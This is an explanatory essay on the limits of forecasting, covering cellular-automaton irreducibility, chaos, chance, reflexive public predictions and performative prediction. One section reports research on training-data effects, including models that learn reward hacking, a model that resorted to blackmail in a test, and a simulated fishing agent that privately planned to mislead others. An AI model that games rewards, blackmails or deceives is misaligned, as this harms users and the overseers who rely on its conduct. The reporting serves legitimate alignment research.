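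Both theorems require unlimited space. A board with *N* cells and *k* states per cell has only *k*^*N* configurations, so it must start repeating within that many ticks, and an algorithm can always determine its future by running it until it repeats. This is rarely practical, since even a ten-by-ten Life board has more than 10³⁰ configurations. Wolfram points out that for a universal automaton on a finite board, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that such problems take exponential time. Real crowds and markets are finite too, so the amount of computation an answer takes matters more for them than whether an algorithm exists.

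A universal system need not be unpredictable in every sense. Theyssier (2021), in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, shows that hard short-term prediction and undecidable long-term prediction can each occur without the other. One of his examples uses *freezing* automata, in which each cell can move through its states in only one direction. Ollinger and Theyssier (2019), in *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata*, note that simple epidemic models are of this type, because people go from susceptible to infected to recovered and never back. Predicting a freezing automaton on a single row of cells for a fixed number of steps is always easy, since the problem is in NC. Yet some of these automata can carry out any computation, very slowly, which makes it undecidable whether a given cell will ever reach a given state.

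In Theyssier's opposite example, a marker travels back and forth inside a walled zone. On each round trip it carries out one step of a P-complete automaton stored there, and the zone loses a cell every time the marker hits a wall. Predicting a fixed number of steps is P-complete, but every finite zone soon shrinks to nothing, so the final outcome is easy to predict.

Whether an automaton counts as universal also depends on how much computing is allowed in decoding its output. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) shows that even a trivial automaton can count as universal if the decoding is unrestricted, because the decoder can then do all the computing.

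### Collectives with simple members

The cells of Rule 110 respond to their neighbours, but people in a large population may all respond to the same signal, such as a government decision. In *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) analysed such a model and found a sharp boundary between cases that are easy to predict and cases that are hard to predict.

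Their model has any number of identical automata, each in one of *k* states. At every tick, all of them receive the same signal, 0 or 1, and each moves to a new state that depends on its current state and the signal. A global rule sets the signal based on the number of automata in each state. The authors suggest imagining a government that acts on opinion polls, with the states as citizens' moods.

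What matters is whether the rule has to name a particular state. "Send 1 if at least 51 citizens share a mood" names none, whereas "send 1 if at least 51 citizens are happy" names one. If the rule names no state, we can predict every citizen's mood at any later tick in polynomial time, even if the tick number has hundreds of digits. The proof is short:

1. Citizens in the same mood receive the same signal and so have the same mood at the next tick. Groups can merge but never split.
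2. Until a merger happens, the list of group sizes stays the same. A rule that names no mood depends only on this list, so the signal stays the same too.
3. Under a constant signal, every citizen is going round a fixed cycle of moods within *k* ticks. If no groups have merged by then, none ever will.
4. There can be fewer than *k* mergers, so simulating at most *k*² ticks is enough. After that, everything repeats.

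Buss and colleagues prove that prediction is PSPACE-complete for every rule that can't be written without naming a particular state. They do this by building populations that imitate a computer with limited memory. They comment that only rules that ignore the differences between states seem to lead to predictable behaviour.

That comment is too pessimistic when there are few moods. They also show that prediction is easy under every rule if the number of states is fixed. With three moods, there are at most three groups to follow, each in one of three moods. This gives 27 arrangements, so the population starts repeating within 27 ticks, regardless of its size. The hard cases need many automata with many states each.

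It can also be impossible to tell which kind of rule one has. "Every mood is as common as happiness" names a mood, but it means the same as "all moods are equally common", which doesn't. Buss and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always detect when such a rewording exists. So even when the boundary between predictable and unpredictable collectives is precise, we may be unable to tell which side a given collective is on.

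In their model all members are alike. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, mixes members that follow different rules. The cells in his row follow elementary rules 36, 37 and 5 in a repeating order. Each of these rules, used alone, soon gives a frozen or oscillating pattern that is easy to predict. If we write each 0 of Rule 110 as the block 100 and each 1 as 000, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. The mixture is therefore universal, and predicting it is P-complete.

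In simulations with at least 256 blocks in a ring, between 91 and 100 per cent of runs from random starts eventually settled into imitating Rule 110 across the whole row. But a row that follows Rule 110 isn't necessarily computing anything difficult, since the proof that Rule 110 is universal needs a specially prepared starting pattern. A safer conclusion is that checking each type of member separately can miss what a mixed population can do.

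### Typical starts and exact states

P-completeness and undecidability both concern worst cases. A few specially built starting patterns are enough to make a problem hard, even if the rest are easy. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, published in 1984, exploits the easy ones. In Life, influence travels at most one cell per tick, so an eight-by-eight block determines its central four-by-four block two ticks later. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it and looks it up whenever the same block appears, anywhere on the board and at any tick. It then combines stored results into 16-by-16 blocks, whose centres it can advance by four ticks, and keeps doubling both the block width and the number of ticks.

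A glider gun repeats in both space and time, so nearly every block is already stored, and Hashlife can jump ahead by billions of ticks and still give the exact pattern. In a disorderly pattern few blocks recur, so the method saves little computation. Both patterns follow the same universal rule, so how quickly we can predict a pattern depends on the pattern as well as the rule.

A proof that most starts are hard would be much stronger. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a secure pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits. Without the key, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, which would mean that deterministic systems can be unpredictable from typical starts. But the conjecture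 is unproved, and the theorems about Life and Rule 110 don't cover typical starts.

The results on fixed numbers of steps also concern exact states. An observer without the computing power to simulate Life can still learn what kinds of objects it produces and how they move and interact, as Finzi and colleagues point out. Air molecules move chaotically, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas law *pV* = *nRT*, and some automata also have a predictable large-scale description. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading and concludes from the gas example that irreducibility only reflects a failure to find the right variables. That doesn't follow, because whether a Life pattern ever settles is a single yes-or-no fact about the whole pattern, and it is undecidable.

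### Defining irreducibility

None of these theorems proves that simulation is the only way to reach a system's later state. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define this claim precisely. Requiring every method to pass through the same states as the system is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and undo the alteration at the end. They think that requiring only that no method be faster is not enough, because intuitively every method must also follow roughly the same path.

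Their definition compares simulation with every program that can compute the system's *n*th state for all *n*. The system is irreducible if each such program, while it runs, must produce data from which a second program can quickly recover all the earlier states in order. "Quickly" means in much less time than simulation needs for an average step. It follows that no program can be faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. If one were, we could pause it at each stage, recover the current state and carry on, adding almost no time. That would give us a simulation faster than the fastest simulation, which is impossible.

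Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving that any specific system meets this definition. Their candidates include Rule 110 and another elementary automaton, Rule 30, which grows a disordered pattern from a single 1. Rule 110's universality doesn't settle whether it qualifies, because they start it from a single 1 too, without the prepared background that Cook's construction requires. At least one of their candidates, the number 2ⁿ written in decimal, appears to fail, because repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method takes little more than *n* steps, while writing out all the earlier powers takes about *n*². A sequel, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), cites work suggesting that irreducibility can also depend on how one represents the problem.

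Later writers have sometimes assumed the property that Zwirn and Delahaye couldn't prove. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) states as a theorem that nobody can predict an irreducible system substantially faster than by simulating it, but this restates its definition of irreducibility. The paper also claims that organisms with several interacting "organic codes" are necessarily irreducible, which is ambitious given that there seems to be no proof of irreducibility even for Rule 30.

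*Governing the Rule Space* (2026), on the regulation of quantum technologies, is more careful. It acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated irreducibility for legal or social systems, and uses the idea only as a working hypothesis. It argues that if some social changes have no reliable predictive shortcut, then regulation that relies entirely on prediction is fragile. This argument doesn't need a proof of irreducibility, because regulators who lack a shortcut today are in the same position whether or not one exists.

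## Chaos and chance as separate limits on forecasting

The irreducibility results concern a forecaster who knows the rule and the starting state exactly and lacks only a fast way to compute the outcome. People who forecast crowds, markets or the weather usually measure the starting state with some error, and chance events may intervene before the forecast date. Either problem can ruin a forecast even when the computation is easy.

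### How small errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even though its rules leave nothing to chance. Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues (1986), in *Chaos*, give the example of an idealised billiard table on which the balls lose almost no energy. The balls are round, so each collision multiplies any small error in their direction. If a player with perfect control over the cue ignored the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the galaxy, their prediction of the cue ball's path would be wrong after a minute.

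A chaotic system is sensitive to small changes at every point of its motion, whereas a rock on a hill is sensitive only at the top, where a tiny push decides which way it will roll. Granovetter's crowd of 100 is more like the rock. Changing one person's joining point stopped the riot because each joining point belonged to just one person. With two people at every joining point from 0 to 49, the same change would have made no difference.

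How far ahead can we predict a chaotic system? Call the starting error δ and the largest error we can tolerate Δ. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average rate at which small errors grow, so that after time *t* the error is about δe^(λ*t*). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon, which *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* writes in the same form:

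*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If λ is 0.5 a day, the starting error is 0.01 and we can tolerate an error of 1, then *T* = 2 × ln 100, or 9.2 days. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement adds 2 × ln 10, or 4.6 days. To forecast 30 days ahead, we would have to measure the start about 33,000 times more precisely. Better measurement is the right remedy for chaos, but the precision required grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

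Those numbers are invented, but weather forecasting is similar. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that growing errors limit useful day-by-day forecasts to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's errors in the starting state to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. They used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, to search for better starting states for past forecasts, and found some that gave useful forecasts for at least 33 days.

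This search relied on hindsight, so it can't be used to forecast the weather 33 days ahead. The improved starting states also helped less in an independent weather model, which suggests that some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's errors. A model that damps small errors more than the real atmosphere does would also make long forecasts look too easy. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether accurate AI weather models miss the butterfly effect in this way.

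The horizon formula also assumes that a single growth rate, λ, is enough. According to *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, the true horizon in turbulence may be unrelated to λ. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so a tiny error grows at the pace of the small eddies until it is as large as they are, and then its growth depends on the slower ones. A market with both split-second traders and pension funds may also have this range of timescales, so a horizon calculated from its fastest movements could be far too short for its slower ones.

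Forecasters who don't know the rules of a simple chaotic system can still make short forecasts of it. They can look for a past state close to the present one and expect events to take the same course for a time of roughly 1/λ, which is two days in the example above (Sornette and Osorio, 2010, *Prediction*).

### A chaotic system with a shortcut

Crutchfield and colleagues claim that no formula can express the behaviour of a chaotic system, and therefore that no shortcut to predicting it is possible. This is wrong, and a standard toy model of an animal population shows why. In the *logistic map*, *x* is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and each generation follows from the one before:

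*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

The map is chaotic when the growth parameter *r* is 4. But in that case we can write the starting value as *x*₀ = sin² θ for some angle θ. Then 1 − *x*₀ is cos² θ, and the next value is 4 sin² θ cos² θ, which equals sin² 2θ by the double-angle identity. Each generation simply doubles the angle:

*x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

If θ = 10°, the starting population is about 0.03. The function sin² repeats every 180°, so for generation 1,000 we need only the remainder of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10 divided by 180. These remainders repeat in a short cycle as the power of two grows, and the one we need is 160. The population is therefore sin² 160°, or about 0.117, which we found without computing the 999 generations in between. Most starting angles take more work, because the formula needs about one more binary digit of θ for each generation ahead. Using the formula is still much less work than carrying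 all those digits through every generation.

Now suppose we know the starting angle only to within a millionth of a degree. The error doubles every generation, so it exceeds one degree after 20 generations and 180 degrees after 28. The formula still works, but it gives no useful information about generation 1,000. Crutchfield and colleagues are right that prediction fails here. It fails because we don't know the starting angle precisely enough, and calculating faster can't fix that.

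In Rule 110, the programmer sets every cell, so there is no starting error to grow. But unlike the logistic map, it has no known shortcut, and predicting *t* steps ahead is P-complete.

A chaotic system can have very regular statistics even past the forecast horizon. Repeated doubling spreads a small range of angles evenly over the 180 degrees. The population exceeds 0.9 whenever the angle is within 18.4 degrees of a right angle, which covers 36.9 degrees out of 180. From almost any start, the population therefore exceeds 0.9 in about 20 per cent of generations, though we can't say which ones.

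It can also remain possible to identify the threshold at which chaos begins. Crutchfield and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney rotated a fluid between two cylinders. At low speeds the flow was steady. As they increased the speed, the flow oscillated at one frequency, then at two. At a critical speed, a continuous range of frequencies suddenly appeared, as expected at the onset of chaos. An engineer could stay below that speed without being able to predict the turbulent motion above it.

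### Chance and the Pólya urn

With chance, the missing information concerns events that haven't happened yet, so even a perfect measurement of the starting state can't supply it. The Pólya urn, for example, begins with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. We know the starting state and the rule exactly, and each step takes almost no computation.

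In every run, apart from a set of runs with total probability zero, the share of red balls settles on some value. It might be 12 per cent in one run and 83 per cent in the next, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. But we can work out how often each share occurs without a single run. The probability that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The same goes for two blues, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely:

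1. A particular sequence with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours.
2. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), which doesn't depend on *k*.

In the long run, the share of red is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. For example, red has a one in ten chance of ending up with more than 90 per cent of the urn.

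This spread comes from the added balls as well as from randomness, because the added balls preserve the effect of early chance draws. If we put each ball back without adding another, the proportion of reds after 1,000 draws will be within about three percentage points of one half in 95 per cent of runs. The lasting effect of early draws also lets us forecast a run once it is under way. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share of reds will be between about 60 and 78 per cent with 95 per cent probability.

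Chance and irreducibility limit prediction in different ways. A long list of coin tosses has no description shorter than itself, and no amount of computing will predict it. Rule 110's output from a simple start has a very short description, as does the slime in 2-2 Life, and the difficulty is the time it takes to compute the output from that description. Sornette and Osorio write that most dynamical systems are provably irreducible, on the grounds that no rule shorter than their output can generate it, but that criterion fits the coin tosses and not Rule 110.

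### Eight histories of the same songs

Bestsellers may owe their success to early luck, as a colour in the urn does, but we normally can't check because we see only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate them and download them.

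The researchers ran two experiments in succession, randomly assigning participants in each to one of nine groups. In eight groups, called "worlds", people saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. The ninth group saw no download counts, so its members chose independently. Salganik and colleagues report that each world had about 700 participants and the independent group about 1,400. All songs started with zero downloads in every group.

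The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them in one column, with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the current top song in the first experiment and almost 50 per cent in the second.

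Success varied a great deal between worlds. Salganik told KWIT (2014) that the song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th out of 48 in another. To measure this variation across all songs, the researchers averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. In both experiments, the average difference was larger between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. It was about 50 per cent larger in the second experiment than in the first, but Salganik and Watts note that this increase falls just short of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06). The evidence that social influence makes success less predictable is therefore stronger than the evidence that increasing the influence reduces predictability further.

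Inequality rose more clearly. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs have an equal share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, so the ranges don't overlap.

Songs differed in appeal, unlike the colours in the urn. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Averaging over worlds removes much of the luck. Songs' average ranks over the eight worlds of the first experiment correlated at 0.93 with their average ranks in the second, which had similar participants. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older and more international participants, that correlation fell to 0.52, so even an average over many worlds is a forecast for one kind of audience.

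Salganik and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that this unpredictability is inherent and that no further knowledge of the songs or the participants would remove it. Their groups were alike on average, but someone who knew each person's taste and the exact order of arrival might have predicted each world. *Mastering Uncertainty* distinguishes true randomness, such as the roll of a fair die, from ignorance, and attributes much of what we call unpredictable to ignorance. Yet a die also obeys mechanics, and we treat its roll as chance because nobody can measure the throw well enough. Similarly, a record company planning a release could learn from more market research which songs people like, but not who will happen to download one first.

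### Four obstacles compared

Real collectives can be both chaotic and subject to chance. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that a chaotic system amplifies even tiny chance disturbances, so reducing the noise only delays the failure of a forecast. Forecasts about people face a further obstacle, *reflexivity*, in which a published prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a warning that a bank will fail can start a run that causes the failure.

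The table lists what a forecaster lacks in each case, using the five kinds of question from the first section. Under chaos or chance, an event question can often be answered only with a probability, and it can be undecidable in systems that imitate a computer.

| Obstacle | What the forecaster lacks | What helps | What stays answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | The exact starting state | Better measurement | The state question up to the horizon; often the distribution and threshold questions beyond it |
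| Chance | The results of future chance events | Repeated runs, or a theorem about their frequencies | The distribution question |
| Irreducibility | A method substantially faster than simulation | Computing power | The state question as far ahead as the computer can simulate; the bound question where a proof exists |
| Reflexivity | People's reactions to the forecast | Control over publication | The bound question, if the bound holds however people react |

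## Predictions that the agents read

Unlike a weather forecast, a published election poll can change the outcome it predicts. After the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, social scientists debated whether this reflexivity made correct public predictions impossible. Two papers from 1954 argued that it did not. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, used the price of a commodity as its example, and Herbert Simon's paper used election polls.

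### Correct announcements as fixed points

Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *p* of a town will vote for a proposal. Let *f*(*p*) be the share that votes for it after reading the announcement. The announcement is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a *fixed point* of *f*.

A fixed point always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or positive at *p* = 0 and zero or negative at *p* = 1. The gap is also continuous, so it can't change sign without passing through zero, and it must be zero for some *p*. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

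A correct announcement can exist and still be hard to find. Imagine a forecaster who doesn't know *f* and keeps announcing the latest outcome as the next forecast. Consider three groups of people:

- **Voters** like to back a winner, and *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The correct announcement is 0.6.
- **Beachgoers** dislike crowds, and *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*². The correct announcement is about 0.618.
- **Diners** all go to a restaurant if the forecast share is below one half, and all stay at home otherwise. No announcement is correct.

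| Announcement | Voters | Beachgoers | Diners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2nd | 0.400 | 0.640 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.500 | 0.590 | 1 |
| 4th | 0.550 | 0.651 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.575 | 0.576 | 1 |

The error halves each time for the voters but grows for the beachgoers, because near 0.618 the beach outcome changes about 1.24 times as much as the announcement. The beach forecasts eventually swing between almost nobody and almost everybody. A forecaster does much better by moving only halfway from the last announcement to the last outcome, which takes the forecast from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.618.

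Moving more cautiously doesn't help with the diners, because their response isn't continuous. No finite group has a strictly continuous response, since each person who changes their mind makes the share jump slightly. But the forecaster can always announce a share that is off by no more than the largest jump. If 1,000 diners all had different switching points, the forecaster could get within 0.001, but these diners all switch at the same forecast.

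*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims that accurate prediction is always possible, however people react. The paper uses a statistical standard called outcome indistinguishability, which counts forecasts as accurate if a chosen set of tests can't distinguish real outcomes from ones generated using the forecasts. The claim is therefore compatible with the diners example. For instance, a forecaster could toss a coin each day to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.50. The restaurant would be full on about half the days, so the forecasts would be nearly right on average even though each day's forecast would be badly wrong.

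### What the forecaster has to know

By the theorem, a correct announcement exists, but the forecaster has to know *f* to calculate it. Palacio-Vera stresses that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If the voters react only half as strongly as expected, *f*(*p*) becomes 0.3 + 0.25*p*. Announcing 0.6 then produces 0.45, and the correct announcement would have been 0.4.

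Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of making a correct *private* prediction. That seems too optimistic, since a public forecaster must also know how much the public trusts them. Chance adds another difficulty. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

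More than one announcement can also be correct. Suppose a forecaster predicts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their money, and *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Announcing 0.4 leads 35 per cent to withdraw, and repeatedly announcing the latest outcome brings withdrawals down towards zero. Announcing 0.6 leads 65 per cent to withdraw, and the same procedure pushes withdrawals up towards 100 per cent. "Nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" are both correct if people believe them, so a trusted forecaster helps determine whether the bank fails. Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether the forecaster had foreseen bank runs or caused them.

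Palacio-Vera traces the difference to two types of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like the bank's customers, while "hermits" do the opposite, like the beachgoers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even when a correct private one doesn't. In a group with enough hermits, people who learn from their mistakes settle into a stable pattern. A correct public prediction is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it.

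### Measuring how people react

Measuring *f* for a real population is difficult. In *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, Bartels used surveys from the 1980 American primaries to estimate how people's expectations about who would win the nomination affected their own preferences. The results supported the usual belief that bandwagons matter in these campaigns. But Bartels also found that preferences strongly influenced expectations, with people expecting their own favourite to win. A simple correlation between the two would therefore exaggerate the reaction to a forecast.

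British elections between 1885 and 1910 are a natural test because constituencies voted on different days and later voters could read the early results. Yet *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that scholars still dispute whether early leaders normally gain or lose support, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and type of election. So a forecaster may not know whether *f* slopes upwards or downwards, let alone its exact form.

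The randomised Music Lab experiments gave cleaner evidence that people follow others' choices. But participants saw how many times others had already downloaded each song, and people may react differently to a forecast.

### Performative prediction

Organisations that don't know how people will react often fit a statistical model, act on its predictions, collect new data and fit the model again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this retraining converges on a stable model. In one of their examples, a bank charges high interest to customers who its model predicts are likely to default, and the high interest makes them more likely to default.

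Let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. A *loss function* measures the prediction error. At each round, retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. Three numbers determine whether this process must converge:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the parameters change by a distance *d*, the data distribution shifts by at most ε*d*. The shift is measured as *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
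- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in either the parameters or the data.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards everywhere, so that its slope increases by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters.

Suppose two models differ by *d*. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε*d*. Since the slope increases by at least γ per unit, the best parameters for the two sets of data differ by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If ε < γ/β, this is less than *d*, so each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge on a single point. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing.

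In the voter and beachgoer examples, if the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, and ε is the steepest slope of *f*. For the voters, ε is 0.5, which satisfies the condition. For the beachgoers, it is 2, which doesn't.

When retraining settles, the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. The stable choice of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

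If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75 per cent, and the coin does land heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83 per cent. Heads then comes up only 77 per cent of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" describes only the forecaster's score, and borrowers might prefer a bank that didn't make their defaults more predictable.

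Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with ε between γ/2β and γ/β in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own data, so convergence doesn't prove that a forecast is good.

Later work has extended the method to more cases. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks because very different parameters can give the same predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys newer retraining methods, including one that penalises large changes between rounds, much as the cautious forecaster moved only halfway.

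### Models trained on predictions about themselves

Large language models learn from internet text, which includes many predictions that AI systems will deceive people or seek power. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) raises the possibility that such text makes models misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of a request. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude often does this and another in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Training the largest model tested on the first set raised its rate of reward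 hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while training it on the second lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. Realistic *post-training*, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed nearly all of the most harmful effects and greatly weakened the rest. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For two of the models, synthetic documents about AIs choosing well or badly in high-stakes situations made up about 1 per cent of the text. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

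| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9 | 6 |

The documents about aligned AIs had a large effect that extended to new scenarios, while those about misaligned AIs had a small effect that didn't. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They trained only one model of each type, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

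OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers added 230,000 documents of one kind or the other before training the model to reason, and left out safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document gave similar results on most tests, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores didn't differ significantly.

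Anthropic reports more favourable results from positive text, saying that stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like this text. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company also thinks that text portraying AI as evil was the main reason its Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test. The success of positive stories is only weak evidence for this explanation, because they could help even if the blackmail had another cause.

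These experiments show that text about AI behaviour can influence models, but they don't provide the function *f* that a forecaster would need. The researchers compared documents about good behaviour with documents about bad behaviour, but not forecasts of different cheating rates among agents, such as 10 per cent and 20 per cent.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) measured effects on a group by simulating five language-model agents that share a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubles each month up to that limit, so a full lake refills if each agent catches 10 tons that month. Five ordinary agents, based on Qwen3-32B, kept the fishery going for the full 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one agent with a copy trained on Tice and colleagues' text about misaligned AIs, only 5 of 15 groups lasted the 12 months.

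A copy trained on documents in which most users of AI exploit others did even more damage. It caught 23 tons on average in the first month, and none of its 15 groups survived. In every run it privately planned to mislead the other agents. When the replacement had instead read that users mostly want to help others, 14 of 15 groups survived, so training on documents doesn't by itself ruin the fishery. But only 6 of 15 groups survived when all five agents had read those kinder documents, so the effect of training one agent on a text is a poor guide to the effect of training the whole group on it.

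## Coarse-graining, renormalization and universality

Most of the obstacles described so far apply to exact states or individual runs, but we often want to know much less. *Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only some larger-scale information, such as the density of traffic instead of the position of every car. If the coarse description follows a simple rule of its own, we can predict it without tracking the parts, even when nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the parts.

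### A simpler rule for blocks of cells

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such rules among the 256 elementary cellular automata. They divide a row of cells *a* into blocks of *N* cells, and a function *P* turns each block into one new cell. *P* has to lose information, so some different blocks must give the same new cell. They then look for a second automaton *B* that makes the following true of the original automaton *A*: running *A* for *N* steps and then coarse-graining gives the same row as coarse-graining first and then running *B* for one step. In symbols, for every starting row *a*,

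*P*(*A*ᴺ(*a*)) = *B*(*P*(*a*))

Repeating this argument extends the result to any number of steps. Someone who wants only the coarse row can therefore coarse-grain the starting row and run *B*, without running *A*.

One of their examples is Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. *P* maps each block of three cells to a single cell, turning 111 into 1 and every other block into 0. To find *B*, we need to know when a block will be 111 three steps later.

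1. Suppose three adjacent cells are all 1 after a step. If the left one came from 100, the middle one came from a triple starting with 00, which must be 001. The right one then came from a triple starting with 01, but those give 0. If the left one came from 001, the middle one already fails in the same way. So all three came from 111, which means there were five 1s in a row before the step.
2. By the same argument, those five 1s came from seven, and the seven from nine.
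3. Conversely, nine 1s in a row always leave seven, then five, then three.

A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start. This is Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Every run of 1s loses a cell at each end per step, so we can calculate that a run 101 blocks long will vanish after 51 steps of Rule 128, or 153 steps of Rule 146.

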